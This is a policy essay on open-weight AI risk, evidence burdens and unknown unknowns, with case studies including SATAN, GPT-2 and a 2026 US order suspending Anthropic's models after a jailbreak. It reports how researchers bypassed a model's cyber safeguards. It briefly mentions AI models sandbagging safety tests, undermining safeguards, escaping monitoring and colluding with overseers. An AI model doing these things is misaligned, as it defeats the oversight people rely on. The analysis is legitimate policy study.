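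NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of the same study, covers unforeseen effects. The agency wrote that testing is useful for examining a model's technical abilities but "cannot anticipate the many ways that a model might be used" in society. It expected openness to increase both risks and benefits, because more people can think of uses for an open model. It compared this to the World Wide Web, whose early supporters hoped it would bring people together and didn't foresee that it could also make them lonely. In comments quoted in the chapter, Microsoft warned that "unknown risks will emerge" even when developers take all reasonable precautions, and Mozilla urged policymakers not to ignore how much is unknown about the benefits.

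The agency recommended that the government monitor open weights but not restrict them "at this time". The government would collect evidence, if necessary by requiring developers to submit to audits, and restrict some models later if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. This policy favors opponents of restriction, though it sounds neutral, because releases continue while the evidence is inconclusive. The government would do much of the work of producing evidence, but supporters of restriction would still have to persuade it to act.

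Monitoring keeps open the option of restricting future models, though not those already published. The NTIA admitted that evidence of a danger might appear only after developers had built or released the models that posed it. Its best answer was to track how long open models take to match closed ones. If a closed model shows a new danger first, the government has that long to respond. But NIST estimated the lag at about four months for GLM-5.3, and the NTIA's study took about nine months from the president's order to publication. Monitoring will work only if officials have agreed in advance what they would do.

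### How much evidence is enough?

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that the burden of proof should stay on supporters of restriction. It proposes allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce at lower cost. The evidence would have to meet "a minimum threshold of confidence". The essay compares AI to speech, groceries, electricity and the web, none of which we would restrict without specific evidence of harm. It warns that if only closed models can be at the frontier, the public will depend on a few large companies for an essential technology.

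The essay treats risk as the product of the probability of harm, its size, and our confidence in both estimates. The last factor is questionable. Suppose an expert's best guess is a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion, but she thinks the true chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent. Her uncertainty is as much a reason to think the guess is too low as too high. Marking the risk down for low confidence makes sense if people usually exaggerate dangers they can't measure, which may well be true but also needs evidence.

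The threshold is easier to defend as a principle about freedom. Courts presume that defendants are innocent because punishing an innocent person is a serious wrong and the state should have a good reason before it uses its power, not because most defendants are innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation that citizens can assess is similar. On this view, a government shouldn't ban a model because of a danger it can't describe, even if the danger might be real. A government that follows this principle will sometimes act too late, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't say in the essay how much confidence would be enough.

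Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work or do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. They don't recommend a policy, and the dilemma doesn't favour either side by itself. But waiting is also a decision that could harm people, which the comparison with a criminal trial tends to obscure.

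For some named threats, developers already accept that inconclusive evidence calls for caution. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed them. These companies knew which weapons they were worried about, so they could choose safeguards to match. Nobody can do that for an unknown unknown, so the only precautions left are general ones, such as narrowing access.

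Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for instance, the company never published an account of what had gone wrong. A government that relies only on existing evidence will therefore miss what researchers have not studied and companies have not disclosed.

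Casper and colleagues also give historical examples. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and its clean record made it easier for people to neglect warnings. Statistically, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent. Tobacco companies spent years insisting there wasn't enough evidence to act. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

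These examples support acting on incomplete evidence, but not acting without any. Engineers had warned about a particular part of the shuttle, and doctors had linked smoking to lung cancer. In both cases, people played down a specific harm that others had already identified. The examples also include only warnings that turned out to be right, and a fair test would include false alarms.

The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list fifteen goals, including registering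 powerful models, having outsiders assess them, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one.

Process rules suit unknown unknowns better than the rest of the debate suggests, because regulators can require a company to report incidents without first naming a harm. A duty to report would also make a clean record better evidence of safety. But a ban on publishing weights is a substantive rule, so by Casper and colleagues' own reasoning, thin evidence may count against it. They also probably understate the burden of process rules when they describe the extra paperwork as practically negligible. That is more plausible for Google than for a university group, though limiting the rules to the most expensive models would spare most small developers.

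### The July 2026 letter

The argument became much more public in July 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but not Anthropic.

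The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but rejects prohibition. Its signatories argue that defenders need models as good as those the attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. They add that being closed doesn't make a model safe, since closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and no "premature restrictions". Taken literally, this rules out acting on an unknown unknown, since nobody can demonstrate a harm that nobody has thought of. It might also rule out acting on a known danger until someone has been hurt, depending on whether producing the danger in a test counts as demonstrating harm.

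Amodei answered within days, in a statement that Anthropic published. He agreed with much of the letter and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he didn't accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence could take years.

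Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wrote that whether open models pose a greater risk, and whether anyone can reduce it, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". This would make developers produce evidence without presuming the answer, which is a reasonable way to divide the burden. But the tests he lists are for cyber, biological and alignment risks, all of which people have already identified. A test before release can also show whether a model can help design a virus, but not whether attackers or defenders will make better use of it once millions of people have it, which was the NTIA's point about testing. Nor does Amodei say what should happen to a model whose results are unclear.

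### Who gains from a reason nobody can check?

If the public believes that open models have dangers nobody can describe, companies that sell access to closed models face less competition. Amodei acknowledged that some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, but replied that Anthropic had never advocated one. He wrote that a ban of the kind officials were considering would shield American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

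A company's motives don't make its claim false. Normally we can ignore them and examine the evidence, as other testers did when Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own model. With an unknown unknown there is no evidence to examine, so listeners have to rely on the speaker's judgment and honesty, and a financial interest becomes a much better reason for doubt. Suspicion is therefore more justified for Meta's unexplained "novel safety concerns" of 2025 than for Amodei's statement, in which he names the threats and proposes a way to check them.

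His proposals could still help Anthropic. A large company can afford mandatory tests more easily than a small one, although he would exempt less capable models. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. Both would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. None of this shows that he is insincere, and he had held similar views for years.

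The other side has financial interests too. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software, and free models make their products more attractive. OpenAI and Google also signed, even though they sell closed models. That counts against the simplest charge of self-interest, but signing didn't oblige them to publish their best models. Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, and one of the five was a vice-president at Meta. Since both sides have money at stake, it is better for somebody independent to examine whatever evidence there is.

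### Agreement on testing

Amodei thought mandatory testing before release was "close to a consensus". That is roughly true of testing, but less so of making it mandatory. The AI Frontiers essay would accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release and a written explanation of the decision, if it proved necessary. The industry letter praises evaluation as something openness makes possible, but doesn't ask for it to be required. The larger differences are about what to do when testing is inconclusive.

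| Position | What a developer would have to do before release | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA | Nothing new for now, though audits might become compulsory | Release goes ahead and the government monitors |
| AI Frontiers | Get an outside evaluation, if necessary, and document the decision | Release goes ahead |
| Industry letter | Nothing specified | Release goes ahead |
| Casper and colleagues | Register the model and have it assessed | Limits on release may have to wait |
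| Amodei | Put any sufficiently capable model through mandatory tests | Not stated |
| MIRI | For future systems, be confident that no significant harm would result | The developer withholds the weights |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) asks how anyone can know when the risk of a release is too high if evaluations are better at raising alarms than at giving assurance. When a test raises an alarm, it identifies a danger that most people in this debate would expect the developer to deal with. When a test finds nothing, the result means more if the testers also looked for problems that weren't on their list. But it can't show that there is nothing left to find, so neither the people who wanted proof of safety nor those who wanted proof of danger will have it.

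## What happened when access was restricted on unspecified grounds?

Someone has to decide who may use a tool even when tests can't show whether it is dangerous. In 1995 two programmers published a network scanner despite warnings that it would arm every novice hacker. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in a letter that didn't explain the danger.

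In all three cases somebody had at least a rough idea of the harm, so none is a pure example of an unknown unknown. Such examples may be rare, because people seldom restrict something without a danger in mind, even if they don't disclose it.

### SATAN

SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, was a free program that checked computers over a network for well-known security flaws. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published it on 5 April 1995. The user typed in a machine's name, and SATAN listed the flaws it found in a web browser, with instructions for fixing them.

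People feared SATAN because it worked just as well on other people's networks as on the user's own. Newspapers compared its release to handing out rifles or rocket launchers, and Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics shortly before the release. But SATAN contained no new attacks. It looked for about ten flaws that were already public, and other free scanners existed. The risk was a known unknown, because critics had warned that novices would break into badly maintained networks but nobody had estimated how many would try or succeed.

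No government banned SATAN. Farmer and Venema had announced the release date and circulated a test version, so defenders had some weeks to prepare. Two days before the release, the CERT Coordination Center, which collected reports of attacks on the internet, published a list of the flaws SATAN looked for and how to fix them. A US government team wrote a program called Courtney that warned administrators when somebody was scanning their systems with SATAN.

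The predicted wave of break-ins doesn't show up in CERT's yearly counts. CERT received 1,334 incident reports in 1993, 2,340 in 1994, 2,412 in 1995 and 2,573 in 1996. Reports grew by 75 percent in the year before SATAN's release and by 3 percent in the year of its release, while the number of computers on the internet roughly doubled. The counts make it very unlikely that a catastrophe occurred, but they can't rule out a rise in intrusions that went unnoticed or unreported.

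The benefits were also smaller than supporters might have hoped. At the end of 1996, Farmer scanned about 2,200 websites and found potentially serious weaknesses in nearly two thirds of the prominent ones, which included banks and government agencies. Hardly any of the sites' operators seemed to notice the scans. A free tool for finding flaws had been available for twenty months, but many of the people who most needed it evidently hadn't used it or hadn't acted on the results.

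The first version of SATAN could leak its own password to other websites through the user's browser, which put the administrators who ran it at risk. The newspapers hadn't predicted this flaw, and Farmer and Venema fixed it within weeks.

Security teams now routinely scan their own networks, so the decision to publish SATAN looks right. But the case is only modest evidence about AI models, because every flaw SATAN could find already had a remedy. A model that finds new flaws gives attackers something defenders have had no chance to fix.

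### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could plausibly continue a passage of text for several paragraphs, on 14 February 2019. It declined to publish the full version because it was concerned that people would use it maliciously for misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam or phishing. It also warned that artificial text, images and sound might combine to give malicious people "as-yet-unanticipated capabilities". This warning appealed to unknown unknowns, but it was an aside, and OpenAI's case rested on the named threats. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

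Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating a modest advance, and complained that they couldn't check its claims without the model. The version OpenAI published in February had 124 million weights. It then published versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) presents OpenAI's findings on GPT-2. In a survey by outside partners, readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's output about 95 percent of the time, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had found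 "no strong evidence of misuse".

That last finding is informative because a full-size copy of the model was already public, not just the smaller versions. Two graduate students from Brown University had published the copy on 22 August, after using roughly $50,000 worth of computing time, and OpenAI knew of several other groups that had replicated the model. For the last ten weeks of the restriction, anyone could download a model like the one OpenAI was withholding. Nothing noticeable happened, though ten weeks is a short time and fake text is hard to trace.

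OpenAI correctly predicted the kinds of harm but overestimated the danger of GPT-2. People now use AI to write spam, phishing messages and propaganda, but mostly with much better models that came years later. Building GPT-2 is now a teaching exercise. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, trained a model of the same size in a day for $672.

OpenAI's published list of fears also covered only text meant to deceive readers, not software. Within months, by July 2019, a programmer had built a tool on GPT-2 that completed lines of computer code. Writing code became one of the most valuable uses of language models, and it is closely related to the hacking skills that worry governments in 2026. This is a fairly good example of users discovering what a developer hadn't thought of, but it gives little support for restricting access, because the first users to find this ability did something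 useful with it and the danger appeared only in far more capable models.

The delay didn't do much harm either. It held up some research for a few months, but it gave OpenAI and its partners practice at studying misuse before a release. If OpenAI had withheld the full model until somebody proved it harmless, the model might still be unreleased.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to use in defending their software.

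Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the same day.

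The next day, Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". They gave no further details, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Shortly after 5 p.m., a letter followed from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

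Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited legal grounds for the restrictions. One of them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), was a rule for cases where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter.

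### Anthropic's account

Anthropic responded that night with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which says the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a method of getting past a model's safeguards. This one amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

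Anthropic added that if the government applied the same standard across the industry, it "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. The reasoning is that every safeguard now in use has some narrow bypass, so a rule that recalled a model over a single bypass would recall all of them. Herrera and Nolan report that many specialists agree there is no known technical fix. Anthropic's objection is a narrower version of the complaint that the argument from unknown unknowns would have stopped the printing press.

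A government official responded, in comments to Axios, that other models were not threats because they hadn't reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. That exempts most models but not the ones Anthropic was talking about, since every leading developer expects to reach that level soon. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave its next models to a small group of trusted partners first, at the government's request.

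Anthropic was right about what the standard would imply, but the government didn't stick to it. When the government lifted the order, every model still had a bypass.

Outsiders who saw the evidence mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic chose to show her the report, but other people could also read and check it.

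Anthropic had also helped create the alarm by telling the public for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that a company that describes its product as a munition shouldn't be surprised when a government believes it.

### The government's account

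Officials explained the restriction over the following weeks, mostly through social media and anonymous interviews. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest early explanation. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner had found a way to reach Mythos's cyber capabilities through the consumer model, and that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

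In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness". The article also reports that five companies besides Amazon had found a workaround, and it quotes someone close to Anthropic as saying that the company had never refused to fix anything and had been given no details. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), another official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That was true, and Anthropic had acknowledged the possibility at the launch. The company says the government had explicitly approved the release.

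Press reports gave other reasons. Tom's Hardware recounts a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan describe a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, and that officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it gave more organisations access.

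The June order also followed a dispute from earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Sacks insisted that the June order was unrelated to this dispute. But The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly linked the two. It also reports, citing US officials and company executives, that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

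Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the export-control bureau, finally answered questions on the record in July. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He also said that no other department had done a review and that the law didn't require one. He didn't describe the evaluation or its findings.

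### Undisclosed or unknown?

The government had a specific risk in mind, so this was an undisclosed risk rather than an unknown unknown. However, Anthropic couldn't have known that at 1 p.m. on 12 June from what it was told.

Outsiders can sometimes tell from what officials do next whether a restriction responds to a particular flaw or to a danger nobody has imagined. Officials can say what would end the restriction if they fear a particular flaw, but not if they fear an unimagined danger, because no patch would address it. Sacks asked for a patch the day after the order, so by then it looked like a response to a named danger.

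It is harder to tell whether the named danger was the real reason for the order. A jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners, yet on paper the order did not restrict American users. It also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected organisations. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the Financial Times, in remarks carried by The Irish Times, that export control was "very poorly suited" to what officials were trying to do. The order's terms are much more consistent with a fear of foreign spies obtaining the models than with the Amazon report. But officials may have used export control because it was the quickest power available, in which case the poor fit is not evidence of their motives.

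Once Anthropic and Moussouris had seen the Amazon report, they could argue that it was weak, and other people could rerun the test. Nobody outside the government has been able to check any secret evidence about China in this way. An official who is allowed to keep the reason secret has an incentive to hint at secret evidence even when there is none, and the public can't tell whether it exists unless someone independent is allowed to review it. Mayer Brown notes that an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, partly on the grounds that it exceeded the government's powers.

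### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Talks stalled on the Tuesday, but in a 26 June letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress" and let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, and Fable returned the next day. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models but did not explain how those risks had changed.

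The visible change was a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained an automated classifier to recognise the technique in the Amazon report, and the classifier now blocks that technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before.

The same document gives the best public evidence about how serious the original finding was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. When Anthropic tried this on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model it had offered for months. Anthropic was testing its own defence and had reason to want this result, but the claim is specific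 enough for a rival to refute if it is false. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, which Kessler credited with assessing the risk, tested the new safeguards as well as the old ones that had supposedly failed, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

In return, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to quickly share what it learns about jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond existing tools (its marginal risk), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If everyone had agreed on the scale in May, the Amazon finding would presumably have scored low, and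 the government might have raised it informally instead of issuing an order.

These are real gains, particularly the early access, which could reveal problems nobody has listed. But the government had set up a voluntary scheme for early access on 2 June, ten days before the order, so it might have got most of these gains by asking. Kessler saw an advantage in having acted forcefully, telling the committee that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal". That may well make them more cooperative, but it may also lead them to say less in public about what their models can do, since Anthropic's candour about Mythos was part of what got it into trouble.

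### GLM-5.2

While the two American models were offline, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI (2026) dates the release to 16 June, four days after the order, though other sources give slightly different dates. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

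The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the gap by finding the closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between their release dates. One part of the test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works, with five attempts at each. Another was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two agencies reached similar answers.

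| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so the middle of the range fell from eight months to five and a half. The longer figure for the simulated network is less certain, because AISI had fewer tests of that kind and couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The network also had nobody defending it. But AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also found them cheaper, with GLM-5.2 costing $6.12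 per task and Opus 4.6 costing $15.17 on tasks that both models always solved.

These figures put a rough limit on how long restricting a closed model can keep hacking skills from attackers. Even a permanent ban would work only until somebody publishes an open model with the same level of skill, which on these measurements takes 4 to 7 months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking, and nobody can measure the gap for a skill that has no test, so the delay for an unknown unknown could be longer or shorter.

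AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. On that view, the June order was counterproductive, because it did nothing to slow down Z.ai and cut off many of those defenders from the best closed models for 18 days, about 15 percent of a four-month head start. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after 14 days, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its partners abroad.

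### Did defenders lose more than attackers?

The security researcher Joshua Saxe published an essay on GLM-5.2 while the government's order restricting access to Mythos was in force. Attackers had been wary of hosted models because the companies that run them keep records, but Saxe argues that they could now run a capable model unobserved on eight Nvidia H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere". He expects criminals to sell access to such models, as they already sell stolen passwords and malicious software. Meanwhile, the government had taken Mythos away from defenders, although Mythos was a hosted model that staff monitored for misuse around the clock. Saxe wants policy to focus on getting the best models to defenders quickly, even if some attackers get them too.

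The order had little to do with Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2, which would presumably have happened anyway, so the order isn't to blame for what attackers gained from that model. A fair assessment of the order would compare what attackers and defenders each lost when Fable and Mythos went offline.

Attackers lost very little because Fable blocked most requests related to hacking, and Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate abuse. An attacker who had got into Mythos itself would have lost more. Cutting off such an attacker might have been the best justification for the order if the reports about a China-linked group are true, but nobody has published evidence for them.

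Defenders lost more, but perhaps less than Saxe implies. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, defenders could do the same routine work with Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. Fable's filters also hindered both defenders and attackers. The serious loss was to the organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in important software. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that three days after the order began, a group of security executives asked the government to lift it, arguing that it could help America's adversaries.

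Saxe also described GLM-5.2 as stronger than tests showed. He cited reports that it was about as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but both government institutes found its hacking skills level with those of older models. In AISI's simulated network, it typically stalled around the eleventh of 32 steps. His assessment was premature more than wrong, since GLM-5.3 arrived two months later and was much better at building attacks.

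His main point still holds after these corrections. The government could get Fable switched off within a day, but it had no such power over GLM-5.2. Governments that restrict whichever models they can will tend to restrict the ones that are already easiest to supervise.

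## How do developers and regulators look for risks they have not named?

Amazon's researchers found the flaw behind the June order while testing Fable for a known danger. Finding risks that no one has named takes a different kind of search. OpenAI promised in December 2023 to run such a search continually, but in April 2025 it replaced its safety policy with a version that omitted the search.

### OpenAI's search

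Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company would test its models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. It would rate each risk from "low" to "critical" and release a model only if every rating was "medium" or below once safeguards were in place.

OpenAI wrote that this list was "almost certainly not exhaustive", and made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of the policy's five elements. The Preparedness team would follow new research and monitor how people misused OpenAI's models. If it found a new kind of risk, it would use its monthly report to senior staff to argue for adding a category. The company's leaders would decide, and the board could overrule them. In a talk called *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, the team's leader gave "paranoia" as a guiding principle, because people who carefully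 check whatever seems natural to check can still miss something important.

Under these rules, a danger could block a release only after OpenAI had given it a category. The policy's sample scorecard included a row for unknown unknowns, with an illustrative rating of "low" both with and without safeguards. OpenAI sketched tests that might justify the ratings in each of the other four rows, such as whether security professionals find more bugs with a model's help, but none for unknown unknowns. It is hard to see what such a test could be. A "low" in that row could mean only that the team hadn't found anything yet, but it would still count in favor of release.

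OpenAI also asked the public to describe plausible catastrophic misuses of AI that others might overlook, offering $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. It received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. The misuses described by the winners included setting off a financial crisis, crashing planes, tampering with patients' medicine doses and, in one entry, ransomware, which criminals had already been using for years.

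OpenAI says the exercise uncovered new types of risk, and a team of AI researchers might well have missed some of them. But roughly 70 percent of entrants stressed persuasion, which OpenAI had listed as a category in the same announcement. Most people asked for surprising dangers seem to name ones already in the news. OpenAI could have learned more by counting the ideas that only one entrant had, as in the Good-Turing estimate.

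### Five criteria for tracking a risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the version that left out the search. Under it, the company closely tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: somebody can identify how the capability would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
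4. Net new: people couldn't already cause it, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

An unknown unknown fails the first and second criteria because nobody can trace the path to a harm they haven't thought of. The fifth criterion also excludes some harms that people can describe. Chlorofluorocarbons damaged the ozone layer over decades, and governments then agreed to phase them out, so a similar harm from AI would probably not qualify.

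OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the danger most of its entrants had stressed, saying it didn't fit the criteria. It now deals with persuasion through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research.

In return, OpenAI got a policy that specifies what its staff must do. For each tracked category, the policy describes how the harm would happen, sets thresholds for how capable a model has to be before the risk becomes serious, and lists the safeguards the company must have in place once a model crosses one. The row for unknown unknowns never required anyone to do anything. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the change as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

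Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had dropped its rule against releasing models above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The old ratings already took safeguards into account, so this is less of a change than it sounds.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI still leaves some room for unexpected risks by keeping a second list of "research categories" for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. These include models deliberately doing badly on safety tests and models undermining their own safeguards, which had no categories in 2023. Researchers outside OpenAI had been writing about both for years, so adding them isn't evidence that the 2023 search worked.

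OpenAI tracks AI that speeds up AI research because it fears that new risks could then emerge faster than its staff can identify them. In effect, it is monitoring a source of unknown unknowns, even though it can't monitor those risks directly.

OpenAI's list covered only part of the Hugging Face attack. In the 2025 version, OpenAI warned that a model good at hacking might bypass the barriers and monitoring around it, which would compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. That described the escape more than a year before it happened, but nothing on the list described hundreds of supposedly separate agents organising themselves on a message board. The nearest entry was about a model colluding with the models that oversee it.

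In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, said the company needed a broader approach than the current framework. It discussed monitoring, alignment and security, but did not mention bringing back the search.

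It is also somewhat unclear who would run such a search. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Nine zeros out of twelve

Other companies promise even less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company commits to looking for risks nobody has identified. Nine companies scored zero and the other three scored at most 10 percent, the mark for barely acknowledging a subject. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 had written that attacking their own models might reveal new risks, and Nvidia had written that it might test for "emerging risks".

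The companies' overall scores were low, ranging from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, but no more than 10 percent on this criterion.

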